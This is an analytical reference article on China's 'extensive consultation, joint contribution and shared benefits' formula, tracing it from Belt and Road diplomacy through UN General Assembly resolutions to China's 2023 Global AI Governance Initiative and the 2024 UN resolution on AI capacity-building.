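# China's "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" formula in AI governance

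## The phrase and its Belt and Road origins

"Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" is the usual English translation of 共商共建共享 (*gongshang gongjian gongxiang*), a six-character phrase the Chinese government uses to describe how states should manage their common affairs. Chinese leaders first applied it to the Belt and Road Initiative, the programme of overseas infrastructure, trade and finance that Xi Jinping launched in 2013, and then to global governance in general. In AI diplomacy, it appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, the statement of principles that China announced in October 2023, and in the July 2026 agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

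The Communist Party of China conducts much of its politics through fixed phrases known as *tifa* (提法, roughly "ways of putting it"). Leaders settle on a phrase, ministries and state media repeat it, and a changed or missing word can signal a change of policy. This makes the formula unusually easy to trace from text to text, but repetition alone proves little because an official may just be using the approved language.

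The Chinese phrase is plainer than the English. It puts 共, "together", before three verbs: 商 (discuss or consult), 建 (build) and 享 (enjoy or share in). Nothing in the six characters corresponds to "extensive", "contribution" or "benefits". The phrase also has no subject or object, so a speaker can apply it to a port, a bank or the whole international order. A 2016 commentary on ZJOL, a Zhejiang news site, supplied 大家, "everyone", as the subject, saying that everyone discusses global affairs, builds a better system and shares the results.

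The best source for official definitions is the government's April 2019 progress report, *The BRI progress, contributions and prospects* (China Daily, 2019). It defines extensive consultation as equal participation and full discussion, on the basis of free will, to reach consensus. Joint contribution means all parties are "equal participants, builders and contributors" and share responsibilities and risks. Shared benefits means taking partners' interests and concerns into account so that cooperation is good for all parties.

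The examples under each heading are more informative than the definitions. Those for consultation are forums and trade fairs, listed with their attendance, such as 29 foreign heads of state and government at the first Belt and Road Forum in 2017 and more than 3,600 foreign enterprises at an import expo. None is a case of a partner's objection changing a plan. The examples for contribution include the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a shared institution in a fairly strong sense, which had grown from 57 founding members to 93. They also include the Silk Road Fund, which is Chinese money for projects abroad, with US$40 billion pledged by the government.

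The progress report also ties the formula to a separate phrase, "community with a shared future", Xi's name for the world order China says it seeks. The formula is the method for building that community. Xi introduced the phrase in March 2013, describing a global village whose inhabitants each have in them "a little bit of others" (translation in China Daily, 2025). By 2017 its standard meaning was lasting peace, universal security, common prosperity, openness and a clean environment, with states forming partnerships instead of alliances.

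### From a regional forum to the Party Congress

Xi seems to have first used the formula on 5 June 2014, in a speech to ministers from the Arab states in Beijing. In the English text, China Daily's *Promote the Silk Road Spirit, Strengthen China-Arab Cooperation* (2014), he defines each part in bilateral terms, with China on one side and the Arab states on the other. Consultation requires negotiation to balance the interests and concerns of "both sides", contribution draws on the strengths of both, and the benefits go to both peoples. Xi came to the meeting with an outline of the plan on which he was inviting the ministers to consult. His "1+2+3" pattern for the cooperation put energy at the core, with infrastructure and trade as two wings, and nuclear power, satellites and new energy as three areas for advanced technology.

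The last of the three definitions, shared benefits, varies the most between versions. In the later full translation, both peoples must "benefit equally". In the same-day news report, Xinhua's *Xi urges joint efforts in building Silk Road Economic Belt* (2014), the gains are to reach people on the two sides "in a fairer way". Only the first wording sets a standard that one could check, because "fairer" doesn't specify how fair the division must be.

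In March 2015, China's planning commission and its ministries of foreign affairs and commerce issued the Initiative's founding plan, known as "Vision and Actions". The preface of the bilingual text, China Daily's *一带一路”规划(双语全文)* (2015), gives the formula as the principle on which the Belt and Road must proceed. The chapter on principles does not list the formula, but it reuses much of Xi's explanation from the year before, on interests and concerns, wisdom and creativity, and strengths and potential, with "all parties" in place of "both sides".

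On 12 October 2015, Xi extended the formula from projects to global governance in a speech to a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. He called on China to promote 共商共建共享的全球治理理念, an *idea of global governance* built on the formula. In Xinhua's English report, *Xi stresses urgency of reforming global governance* (2015), Xi describes the reform as a matter of "laying down rules for the international order" and asks for a greater voice for developing countries in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He also defends the UN Charter, whose principles he calls sound but badly implemented.

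The Chinese report of the session, reprinted in the university study reader *坚持和发展中国特色社会主义学习实践活动学习参考* (Northwest University United Front Work Department, 2016), opens with Xi telling the Politburo that the fundamental purpose of China's part in global governance is to serve its own national goals, above all "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". The English report leaves this sentence out and has only a milder remark that China should defend its own interests along with those of developing countries. Most governments take part in international bodies for national ends, so Xi's statement is not unusual. But it does mean that he saw the formula as an instrument of Chinese policy as well as an offer to others.

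Two years later the idea entered the general secretary's report to the Party Congress of October 2017, the Party's most authoritative text until the next congress. Xinhua's bilingual version, *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017), commits China to a 全球治理观 ("view of global governance") defined by the six characters. The surrounding lines are about states, covering the equality of all countries regardless of size or wealth, an active United Nations, and more representation for developing countries. The passage does not mention companies, researchers or citizens' groups.

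### The English versions

Translators have rendered the formula in English in different ways, so readers who search for one English wording will miss it in several of these documents. Two further examples of this variation are the May 2016 message to another China–Arab meeting, in Belt and Road Portal's *Xiplomacy*, and *Building the Belt and Road* (2017), an official account by the Office of the Leading Group for the Belt and Road Initiative that came out just before the first Belt and Road Forum.

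| Date | Occasion | English wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Xi's speech to the Arab states, same-day report | "negotiations, implementation and sharing" | Xinhua |
| March 2015 | "Vision and Actions" | "jointly built through consultation to meet the interests of all" | China Daily |
| October 2015 | Politburo study session | "mutual consultation, efforts and sharing" | Xinhua |
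| May 2016 | Xi's message to the China–Arab forum | "close consultation, joint contribution and shared benefit" | Belt and Road Portal |
| May 2017 | Official Belt and Road report | "shared growth through discussion and collaboration" | Office of the Leading Group for the Belt and Road Initiative |
| October 2017 | Party Congress | "shared growth through discussion and collaboration" | Xinhua |
| April 2019 | Progress report | "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits" | China Daily |

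Different offices did the translating, and some of the differences are only stylistic. Others change the meaning. "Implementation" suggests carrying out a plan that already exists, which 建, "build", does not. The 2017 wording adds "growth", which has no basis in the Chinese, and makes discussion and collaboration the means to it. As a result, the English version of the Party Congress sentence sounds like a description of how China behaves when it takes part in global governance, while the Chinese states a view of how the world should be governed.

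"Wide" and "extensive" consultation are near-synonyms, and both indicate how many parties are heard but not how much weight their views carry. "Joint contribution" implies that each party brings something, such as money, land or labour, while "joint efforts" implies less. *High-Quality Belt and Road Cooperation*, a 2021 report by the Belt and Road Forum's international Advisory Council, uses "joint efforts" and explains the formula as voluntary participation, consensus-building and equal partnership. The English translation of Xi's speech to the third forum in October 2023 used "planning together, building together, and benefiting together". This is closer to the Chinese because it restores the repeated "together" and the verb "build". It is also a stronger promise, since a government can consult its partners after it has made up its mind but can hardly plan with them then.

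### What other leaders signed

The leaders at the first Belt and Road Forum, in May 2017, agreed on a text that altered China's formula. Paragraph 14 of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint communique of the leaders roundtable of the Belt and Road Forum* (2017) bases their cooperation on "extensive consultation and the rule of law", "joint efforts", and "shared benefits and equal opportunities for all".

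The additions fill gaps in the original formula. Parties to a consultation may be very unequal, and the rule of law gives the weaker one something to appeal to. "Equal opportunities" concerns who may compete for the work, and later in the communiqué the leaders stressed the importance of open, transparent and non-discriminatory procurement. They also qualified the whole list with the words "in accordance with our respective national laws and policies", so none of it was very binding. The communiqué does not record who asked for the changes. China did not keep them in its own usage, and both the Party Congress report five months later and the 2019 progress report use the formula without them.

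A paragraph earlier, the leaders welcomed the private sector, civil society and citizens and encouraged them to help in "fostering and promoting friendship, mutual understanding and trust", a much smaller role than helping to choose projects.

### The loan contracts

Loan contracts are better evidence than summits of how far Belt and Road practice matches the formula, because they specify who carries the risk and who may know the terms. *How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern, Sebastian Horn, Scott Morris and colleagues, working with the research lab AidData, examines 100 contracts between Chinese state-owned lenders and public borrowers in 24 low- and middle-income countries. The contracts date from 2000 to 2020 and are worth US$36.6 billion.

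Every post-2014 contract in the sample contained or referred to a confidentiality clause, and most of these clauses barred the borrower from disclosing the terms unless the law required it. About 30 percent of the contracts required the borrower to keep a special bank account as security for repayment. Nearly three-quarters required the borrower to keep the debt out of joint restructuring by the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments, or similar bodies. Contracts from the China Development Bank, one of the two main state lenders, treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default. *How China Collateralizes* (2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that the security was typically cash, often from commodity exports, held in accounts in China.

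These terms seem to conflict most with the official definition of joint contribution. The progress report describes the parties as sharing risks, but a lender with first call on a borrower's export earnings has moved much of its risk onto the borrower. The evidence on consultation is more mixed. The borrowing governments were consulted, since they negotiated and signed the agreements, but their parliaments, citizens and other creditors often could not find out what the governments had agreed to.

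The study used the contracts its researchers could obtain, not a random sample, and the oldest predate the Initiative by more than a decade. The findings therefore describe the practices of Chinese state lenders, who also finance the Belt and Road, better than the average Belt and Road project. Commercial banks also use confidentiality and collateral.

Xinhua's *The Belt and Road Initiative* (2023), the government white paper of October 2023, gives China's general answer to its critics. It denies that the Initiative is a "geopolitical tool" and describes participation as voluntary and free of political or economic preconditions. It also cites debt sustainability principles, a commitment to transparency and "zero tolerance for corruption". In the 2019 progress report, Chinese officials quoted a World Bank model in which the Initiative raises the output of developing countries in East Asia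 and the Pacific by 2.6 to 3.9 percent on average. That is a serious point in its favour, but the figure is a forecast, and a regional average does not show how a given country and its lender split the gain. The assurance about preconditions is harder to reconcile with a contract that makes diplomatic relations a condition of the loan.

The white paper goes further than earlier texts on who should decide. It describes consultation as encouraging "collective decision-making" and allowing every country to offer opinions and proposals. But the government names no body to make these decisions, no voting rule and no procedure for a deadlock. In practice, much of the Initiative consists of separate deals between China and individual partners. By the end of March 2019, China had signed 173 cooperation agreements with 125 countries and 29 international organisations, according to the opening part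 of the same progress report, the Office of the Leading Group for Promoting the Belt and Road Initiative's *The Belt and Road Initiative Progress, Contributions and Prospects* (2019).

Who counts as consulted is just as unclear. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) says consultation covers the Initiative's conception as well as its delivery. Its evidence is that Xi first announced the two halves of the plan in Kazakhstan and Indonesia, which "in itself represents a form of consultation with the host countries". If announcing a plan in a partner country is enough, almost any diplomacy would count as "extensive consultation". "Shared benefits" is no more precisely defined. Official texts variously describe the benefits as equal, fairer, or good for all parties, and a project that gave one side 90% of the gain would still meet the weakest of these standards.

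## The phrase at the United Nations, 2017 to 2022

In September 2017, a version of the formula entered a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. This gave China a much larger audience than the Belt and Road communiqué of May 2017, in which only the governments that came to Beijing had a say.

General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, so a phrase in one rarely binds anyone. Governments still argue over the wording because diplomats reuse it. A negotiator who needs a paragraph quickly will often copy "agreed language", meaning text that members have accepted before, and a delegation that wants it removed then has to explain what has changed. A government can also cite the phrase as a sign that other states consented to the idea behind it.

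In Chinese politics, this falls under "discourse power". *Mixed report card* (2022), a study of China's influence at the UN by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, defines the term as "the ability to exert influence over the formulations and ideas" behind the international order, and reports that Xi considers China weak in it. The study lists "joint contribution", the middle term of the formula, among the phrases China promotes in UN texts, along with "win-win cooperation" and "shared future".

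In *Constructing Stability*, Hung-Jen Wang describes how Chinese diplomats do the same at the East Asia Summit and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, working their language into agendas and rules until it becomes routine. Jacob (2026) points out in *How China Uses Discourse to Erode US Dominance* that China is also keen to retire terms such as "decoupling" and "derisking", which imply that other countries are acting against it.

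### Resolution 71/327

Ecuador introduced the resolution on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *The United Nations in global economic governance* (2017), is mostly about giving the UN a larger role in economic decisions that governments tend to make in smaller bodies such as the Group of 20. Its preamble acknowledges the need to keep improving global economic governance and to strengthen the UN's role "with extensive consultations and joint contribution for the shared benefits". The wording seems to have passed unchanged, since the UN General Assembly's voting record lists this draft, with no revised version, as the adopted text, and the French copy of the finished resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Les Nations Unies dans la gouvernance économique mondiale* (2017), cites the same draft.

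The phrase is easy to miss in English. The plural "consultations" and the odd "for the shared benefits" break up the three parallel terms, so a delegate who did not know the Chinese original could take the line for ordinary UN prose. The phrase is much more recognisable in the Chinese version of the draft, which has the six characters in their standard order and calls them a principle (应本着共商、共建、共享原则) on which states *should* improve economic governance and strengthen the UN. The English version does not use the word "principle", and it has "need" where the Chinese has "should". In English, the phrase also reads most naturally as applying to the UN's role, while in Chinese the principle clearly covers economic governance as a whole.

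The draft was written in English and translated into Chinese. But Chinese is one of the UN's six official languages, so an official in Beijing can accurately quote a UN document on the "principle" of 共商共建共享, even though that principle does not appear in the English text.

Two of China's other phrases are in the operative part of the resolution, which carries more weight than the preamble. The Assembly reaffirms the UN's central role in finding common solutions "in the spirit of win-win cooperation" and in creating "a community of shared future for humankind, based upon our common humanity". UN members had already called for efforts to create "a shared future, based upon our common humanity" in the Millennium Declaration of 2000, before Xi used the idea. The 2017 resolution added "community of" and "for humankind", which turned the agreed language into Xi's phrase.

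The next paragraph gives companies, civil society and academics a role that the Party Congress passage on the formula does not. They may take part in "universal dialogue and consensus on global challenges", although the UN's role is to provide an *intergovernmental* forum for it. This is still a multilateral arrangement, in which states decide.

On 11 September 2017, 86 states voted for the resolution, the United States and Israel voted against, 42 abstained, and the other 63 members recorded no vote. The division was more than a formality, since the Assembly adopts much of its business without a vote. According to the United Nations list of resolutions, it adopted two others that way on the same day, on multilingualism and on cooperation with the Caribbean Community.

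The abstentions came mainly from rich democracies, including Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea and 26 of the European Union's then 28 members. Hungary and Serbia, two of China's closest partners in Europe, were among those abstaining. Most of the votes in favour came from the Group of 77, with a few from other countries such as Russia, Mexico, Turkey and Liechtenstein. Pakistan and Kazakhstan, both central to the Belt and Road, were among the 63 countries that did not vote. Delegations miss votes for many reasons, so their absence probably means little.

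These numbers are not a reliable measure of support for the formula, since neither the United States nor the European Union mentioned it in their objections. The United States objected to the passages on the World Trade Organization and on the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank), and to the request for a new report. These are substantial parts of the text, in which the Assembly commits itself to a "universal, rules-based, open" trading system, calls for "ambitious and expeditious" reform of the two institutions to give developing countries more say, and asks the Secretary-General for concrete options for closer dealings between the UN and groups such as the Group of 20. The European Union objected to the process and to "non-consensus language", which could well include the Chinese phrases, though it did not name them.

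The votes in favour are just as hard to interpret. India voted yes four months after refusing to attend the first Belt and Road Forum. It was much more likely to be supporting its own bloc's position on economic reform than to have been persuaded of a Belt and Road principle. The Lowy Institute's analysis of Assembly voting from 2000 to 2020 found that poorer countries' positions had been fairly steady, and that China had moved towards them since 2015. A shared vote with China may therefore mean that China has joined the majority rather than that it leads the majority.

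Ten days later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi (2017), told the Assembly in *Toward Peace and Development for All* that Xi's call for a community with a shared future had broad international understanding and support. He was describing the idea in general, and it had certainly gained ground at the UN, but the resolution is fairly weak evidence for his claim. The 86 votes came from fewer than half of the UN's members, and they were votes for a package.

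The resolution gave Chinese diplomats a precedent for using the formula in later UN texts, but the English text of the 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building does not contain it.

### Objections to Chinese wording

Western governments became more explicit in March 2018 at the UN Human Rights Council, where China had proposed a resolution on "win-win cooperation". According to Sinopsis' *China's win-win at the UN Human Rights Council*, the first English draft used that phrase in its title and text, but "mutually beneficial cooperation" replaced it during negotiations in which other delegations pushed back. Xi's "community of shared future" stayed in the resolution.

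The change did not satisfy the United States, which called for a vote and cast the only vote against. Britain, Japan and Australia were among the countries that abstained, and the resolution passed easily. Reuters reported that the American diplomat Jason Mack accused China of wanting to glorify its head of state by "inserting his thoughts into the international human rights lexicon". He also argued that the "feel good" language would help autocratic governments at the expense of people whose rights they ought to respect. Switzerland made the narrower complaint that the text's "vague and ambiguous language" weakened human rights principles.

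The Swiss complaint is harder for China to answer than Mack's first one, because vague wording in a human rights text can be a problem whoever wrote it, while a phrase does not become harmful just because Xi used it. If a council resolves to promote "cooperation" without specifying what a state must do, a government under criticism can present the criticism as uncooperative. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group in Geneva, raised a related worry in a 2018 letter to the council's members and observers. It wrote that the terms came from Xi's speeches and that reading them in that context "only raises greater concern about their import".

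As the Lowy Institute's study describes it, that concern is that the "shared future" vision puts states ahead of universal rights, and that its talk of equality hides a hierarchy in which great powers may consult smaller ones as long as the smaller ones do not get in their way. This interpretation of Chinese foreign policy goes well beyond anything in the UN texts, but it explains why some governments are wary of words as mild as "consultation" and "community".

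From 2019 the dispute moved to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Some countries there began asking for separate votes on paragraphs containing "a community of shared future for humankind". Any member can request such a vote, and it tests support for a phrase far better than the vote on resolution 71/327 did, because states can reject the paragraph and still support the rest of the text. Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, reported that more than 100 states voted to keep the phrase in every vote of one such round.

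Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, told the committee that no state had rejected the phrase in its first two years in the resolutions, and called the later requests "outright political manipulation". His account can be true only of the disarmament texts, because the United States had voted against resolution 71/327 in 2017 and the Human Rights Council text in 2018, both of which contained the phrase. At the 2018 vote, the US diplomat also attacked the language directly.

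In November 2021 France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly rejected the phrase in a draft on preventing an arms race in outer space. They said it "sounds innocuous" but had nothing to do with the subject. Irrelevance is a modest ground for objecting, since UN resolutions often include general sentiments that have little to do with their subjects. But the objection fits the worry about agreed language, because a phrase that appears in texts on space weapons, African development and Afghanistan starts to look like a general principle of the organisation.

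The formula has received less attention than "shared future", with one exception. The legal office of US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, includes it in a list of Chinese "phrases of concern". Since April 2022, the office has run a "counter-lawfare" programme to contest what it sees as attempts to reshape international law. USINDOPACOM's *Countering Legal Warfare* (2024) explains that the office's lawyers monitor legal developments and send short "tactical aids" and a newsletter to allies and partners. That briefing carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect US government policy, and the list is probably best read with the same caution, as a sign of what military lawyers are watching for.

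### How far the phrases spread

The Lowy Institute counted the Assembly resolutions that mention "win-win cooperation", "community of shared future" or just "shared future". From 2000 to 2014 there were never more than three mentions a year. The totals in the Lowy Institute's *Figure 10* then run as follows, with a resolution that contains two of the phrases possibly counting twice:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 (to September) |
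|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 6 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

The study describes early, modest success followed by a gradual decline after the United States and others coordinated their resistance. The rise is fairly clear, but the decline is less certain because the numbers are small, 2019 was nearly as high as 2017, and the 2022 figure leaves out the last months of the year, when the Assembly passes most of its resolutions. Some of the mentions may not reflect Chinese influence, since the UN used plain "shared future" before China adopted it. The chart also does not track the "extensive consultation" formula, and a search for the formula's standard wording would miss the awkward English version in resolution 71/327.

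China can spread its language at the UN without a vote. Several UN agencies have signed memoranda on the Belt and Road. China also finances a UN Peace and Development Trust Fund, and the Lowy Institute found that Chinese officials predominate on its steering committee. More than a third of the projects approved since 2018 in the fund's development half have the Belt and Road in their titles.

Opinion in Washington has since hardened. The US House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, in a report written during Donald Trump's second term, concluded that China "has waged a systematic campaign to exploit the UN". The Lowy Institute, whose study the Australian Department of Defence funded, was more cautious and called China's results "mixed". It found, for example, that Chinese nationals had held only 15 of 482 executive posts at the UN between 1971 and September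 2022. There is little dispute that China tries to shape the UN, since its own officials and scholars write about doing so. But the evidence up to 2022 favours the more cautious view of how much it has achieved on wording.

Chinese diplomats reply that wording in UN texts belongs to all the members, whoever proposed it. In the outer space debate they defended "shared future" as "appropriate and pertinent", arguing that people live in an interdependent community. Li said that the objectors opposed the phrase only because China had proposed it. The Chinese position has some merit, since much of the UN's vocabulary began with one government or a small group. The "responsibility to protect", the idea that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities, came from a commission that Canada set up, and few people now think of it as Canadian.

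When the leaders of UN members accepted the phrase "responsibility to protect" in 2005, they named the four kinds of crime it covered and left any use of force to the Security Council. UN members have not done the same for China's formula. Resolution 71/327 leaves the formula's terms undefined, so readers have to rely on the Chinese government's own definitions.

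## China's 2023 AI initiative and the 2024 UN resolution

China extended the formula to artificial intelligence on 18 October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The initiative's text is about two pages long.

*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) recounts that the G7 welcomed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that same month, and that 28 states and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in November. China instead addressed its initiative to partners in its infrastructure programme, many of them developing countries outside the G7.

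### What China proposed

The formula appears once in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), just before the list of proposals. In the English text, China welcomes governments, international organisations, companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals to promote AI governance together "under the principles of extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". The 2017 Party Congress passage had mentioned only states. The ministry's Chinese text calls the formula a 理念 ("idea") that the participants should hold, which is weaker than the English "principles". The 2017 UN resolution had the reverse discrepancy, since only its Chinese version used the word "principle".

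Under the sovereignty proposal, one of the eleven that follow, anyone who provides AI products and services to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. Only the Chinese text adds that they should accept its legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖). The addition matters because a foreign company can follow a local rule while disputing that local courts have any authority over it. China also opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". The Chinese text opposes using an *advantage* in AI technology (技术优势) for these purposes, which points more clearly at the leading AI powers, including China itself.

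On development, China wants every country to have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its "size, strength, or social system". A country without chips, data or engineers can do little with that right, so China also calls for shared knowledge and open-source technology. It opposes forming "exclusive groups" on ideological lines to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The Chinese text describes both the obstruction and the disruption as malicious (恶意), but the English text omits the word. This makes the Chinese more accusatory but also narrower, since a government that restricts exports on security grounds would deny any malice.

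The safety proposals are closer to what Western governments were discussing at the time. China wants a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk and managing each category differently. It also wants developers to make their systems more explainable, keep them under human control and allow others to review, monitor and trace them. The Bletchley participants also agreed on risk-based policies that include safety testing. China does not specify who would do the testing or what would happen to a system that failed.

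The last proposal is to give developing countries more "representation and voice", along with aid to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. It ends with China's support for discussions at the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. This is a modest commitment, because a government can support discussions for years without accepting any particular institution. The Initiative does not specify the institution's powers, membership or voting rules.

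SESEC, a European standards office in China, reported that Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China spoke about the Initiative at a standards meeting in early November 2023. Gao proposed using it as a guiding framework for developing standards and promoting it at major events.

### Who would decide

The invitation is multistakeholder and includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as states. Another of the eleven proposals encourages "active involvement from multiple stakeholders", and the Chinese text uses 多利益攸关方, the standard equivalent of "multistakeholder".

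But the Initiative gives these parties very little authority. Their role is to *promote* governance. The right to develop AI, the claim to equal rules and the protection from interference all belong to countries, while developers mostly have duties. The proposal that welcomes multiple stakeholders also requires "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", which a government could invoke against a civil society group that criticised its AI laws.

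China also endorses "consensus-based decision-making" without naming the parties who must agree. If companies and civil organisations were among them, any one of them could block a decision, and it is hard to imagine China or any other government accepting that. The more natural interpretation is therefore consensus among states, with others consulted along the way, which would make participation multistakeholder but leave decisions to a multilateral process.

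Governments also keep the final say in most Western proposals. In the US-led resolution on AI of March 2024, the UN General Assembly invites companies, civil society and academics to "develop and support" regulatory and governance frameworks. Helping to develop a framework is a more substantial role than promoting governance. However, the invitation applies only "within their respective roles and responsibilities", and those outside government get no vote there either.

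### Three readings of the Initiative

On the most favourable reading, China is making a fair claim for countries that others have left out of AI governance. Zhang Dongdong (2024), a lecturer at Dalian Maritime University, argues in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* that the gains from AI go mainly to rich Western countries, which also dominate the bodies that make its rules, while many developing countries cannot join the discussion. There is a good deal of truth in this complaint. The G7 has seven member states, but its code of conduct was meant to influence developers whose products people use everywhere.

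The usual reply is that China gains from making this case. SESEC expects the emphasis on developing countries to bring China economic benefits in the Global South and strengthen its leadership there. Zhang would probably agree, since the article urges China to lead practical cooperation on AI governance and help break the West's monopoly over "discourse and rules" (话语和规则). The complaint may still be true, but a developing country should ask whether it would get a say of its own or a more powerful spokesman.

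The Initiative also works as a defence of state control. Its sovereignty proposal obliges foreign suppliers to follow local law, whatever that law requires. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, quoted in *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, prohibit content that incites "subversion of state power" or damages "the national image". A foreign chatbot company that followed the Initiative in China would have to enforce those rules. In the privacy proposal, China opposes only the "illegal" collection and use of personal information, which excludes surveillance that a state has authorised by law. The phrase "human rights" does not appear in the Initiative, which refers instead to the "rights and interests of humanity" and of "various groups".

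In China's defence, every government expects foreign companies to obey its laws, and smaller countries have good reason to fear that a foreign AI provider will ignore theirs. The Initiative also lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values and opposes discrimination based on ethnicity, belief or gender. But it doesn't explain what should happen when a local law conflicts with one of these values. The duty to obey the law is more specific than the values, so the law would probably prevail in practice.

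The third reading is that the Initiative responds to American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and other AI technology. The wording on supply chains and coercive measures fits this reading very well. Zhang names the United States as the country that has imposed technological monopolies, blockades and sanctions on Chinese AI, and describes its alliances as an attempt to contain China along ideological lines. But the restrictions take up only part of one proposal out of eleven, and they cannot explain the sections on testing, ethics or privacy. Countries that make no advanced chips have their own interest in an open supply, whatever they think of China.

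### The capacity-building resolution

In 2024, Chinese diplomats brought the development part of this agenda to the UN General Assembly. Tao Wang, a spokeswoman for China's UN mission, announced the planned resolution that spring, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*. She said it would complement other countries' initiatives and focus on helping developing countries benefit fully from AI.

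China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reported that the negotiation involved four rounds of consultations among member states, as well as bilateral talks. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said China had listened to members' "reasonable views and suggestions" and taken them on board. China and 27 other states, none of them Western, submitted the draft to the UN General Assembly on 25 June. Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* noted that more than 140 states, including the United States, had co-sponsored it by the time the Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/311 on 1 July.

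The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its voting record. No state asked for a vote, but that does not mean every state supported the whole text. Co-sponsorship is a stronger sign of support because a government has to ask to be listed. The United States had voted against the 2017 economic resolution.

The English text of the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, contains neither the formula nor the phrase "community with a shared future". The June draft has the same wording, so nobody removed the formula in the last week before adoption.

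The Chinese version needs a separate check because the English and Chinese texts differed so much in 2017. The diplomats wrote the 2024 draft in English, and the Chinese version follows it closely in the title and opening paragraphs. This time, the English has no line that translators could turn into the six-character formula. The closest is a call for partnerships "that bring benefits for all", so a faithful Chinese translation is unlikely to include the formula.

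China may have proposed the formula during the four rounds of negotiation and then dropped it, or may never have proposed it. News reports of the negotiation do not mention the formula. The United States had earlier objected to "shared future", so leaving out both phrases probably made it easier for the United States to sign, but this is a guess about motives and does not show that the two countries made a trade.

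The two documents compare as follows:

| Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Resolution 78/311 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | Included | Not in the English text |
| Equality | "Equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries | "Equal opportunities", with respect for intellectual property |
| National control | Respect for sovereignty and local law | Aid that fits "national needs, policies and priorities"; no mention of sovereignty |
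| Trade and technology | Against exclusive groups, monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Human rights | Phrase not used | Respect for human rights required in several paragraphs |
| Safety | Testing by level of risk; human control | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy"; no testing system |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data | Not mentioned |
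| Role of the UN | Discussions on an institution to govern AI | "Central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
| Military AI | A "prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries | Excluded |

The two texts overlap most on development. The Assembly resolves to close the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and encourages training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which means the owner of the technology has to consent. The resolution provides no money, and the only task it gives the Secretary-General is a report on developing countries' difficulties, to be written "within existing resources".

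Some of the changes in wording are substantive. A country could accuse others of violating its "right" to develop AI. It would find it harder to claim the resolution's "opportunities", which are also easier for others to promise. The Initiative's attack on coercive measures has become a request for a fair business environment that doesn't identify who is at fault. The preamble expresses concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development, but a state that considers its export controls lawful can accept that wording.

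The two governments had accepted the business clause without agreeing on what it prohibited, and Fu used it against the United States on the day of the adoption. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that he thanked Washington for its "positive role" and then criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment.

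The UN's role shrank as well. Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but the Assembly gave the UN a central role only in development cooperation and said it had "an important role to play" in AI capacity-building. A year later, the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance through a separate resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

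### What came from the American text

Much of the resolution's language comes from resolution 78/265, the Assembly's first on AI, which the United States led. The Assembly adopted it on 21 March 2024, also without a vote, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Its 123 co-sponsors included China, which joined only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

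The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appeared in the title of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The draft of the American resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines the phrase at length, covering the stages of an AI system's life from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The Chinese-led resolution repeats this definition almost word for word, including the demand for "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". It drops three items from the end of the American list, namely that AI should be privacy-preserving, oriented to sustainable development and responsible.

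The Chinese-led resolution helped to establish a phrase from a US executive order as "agreed language" at the UN, a status China has sought for its own phrases. It did nothing to establish the "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" formula.

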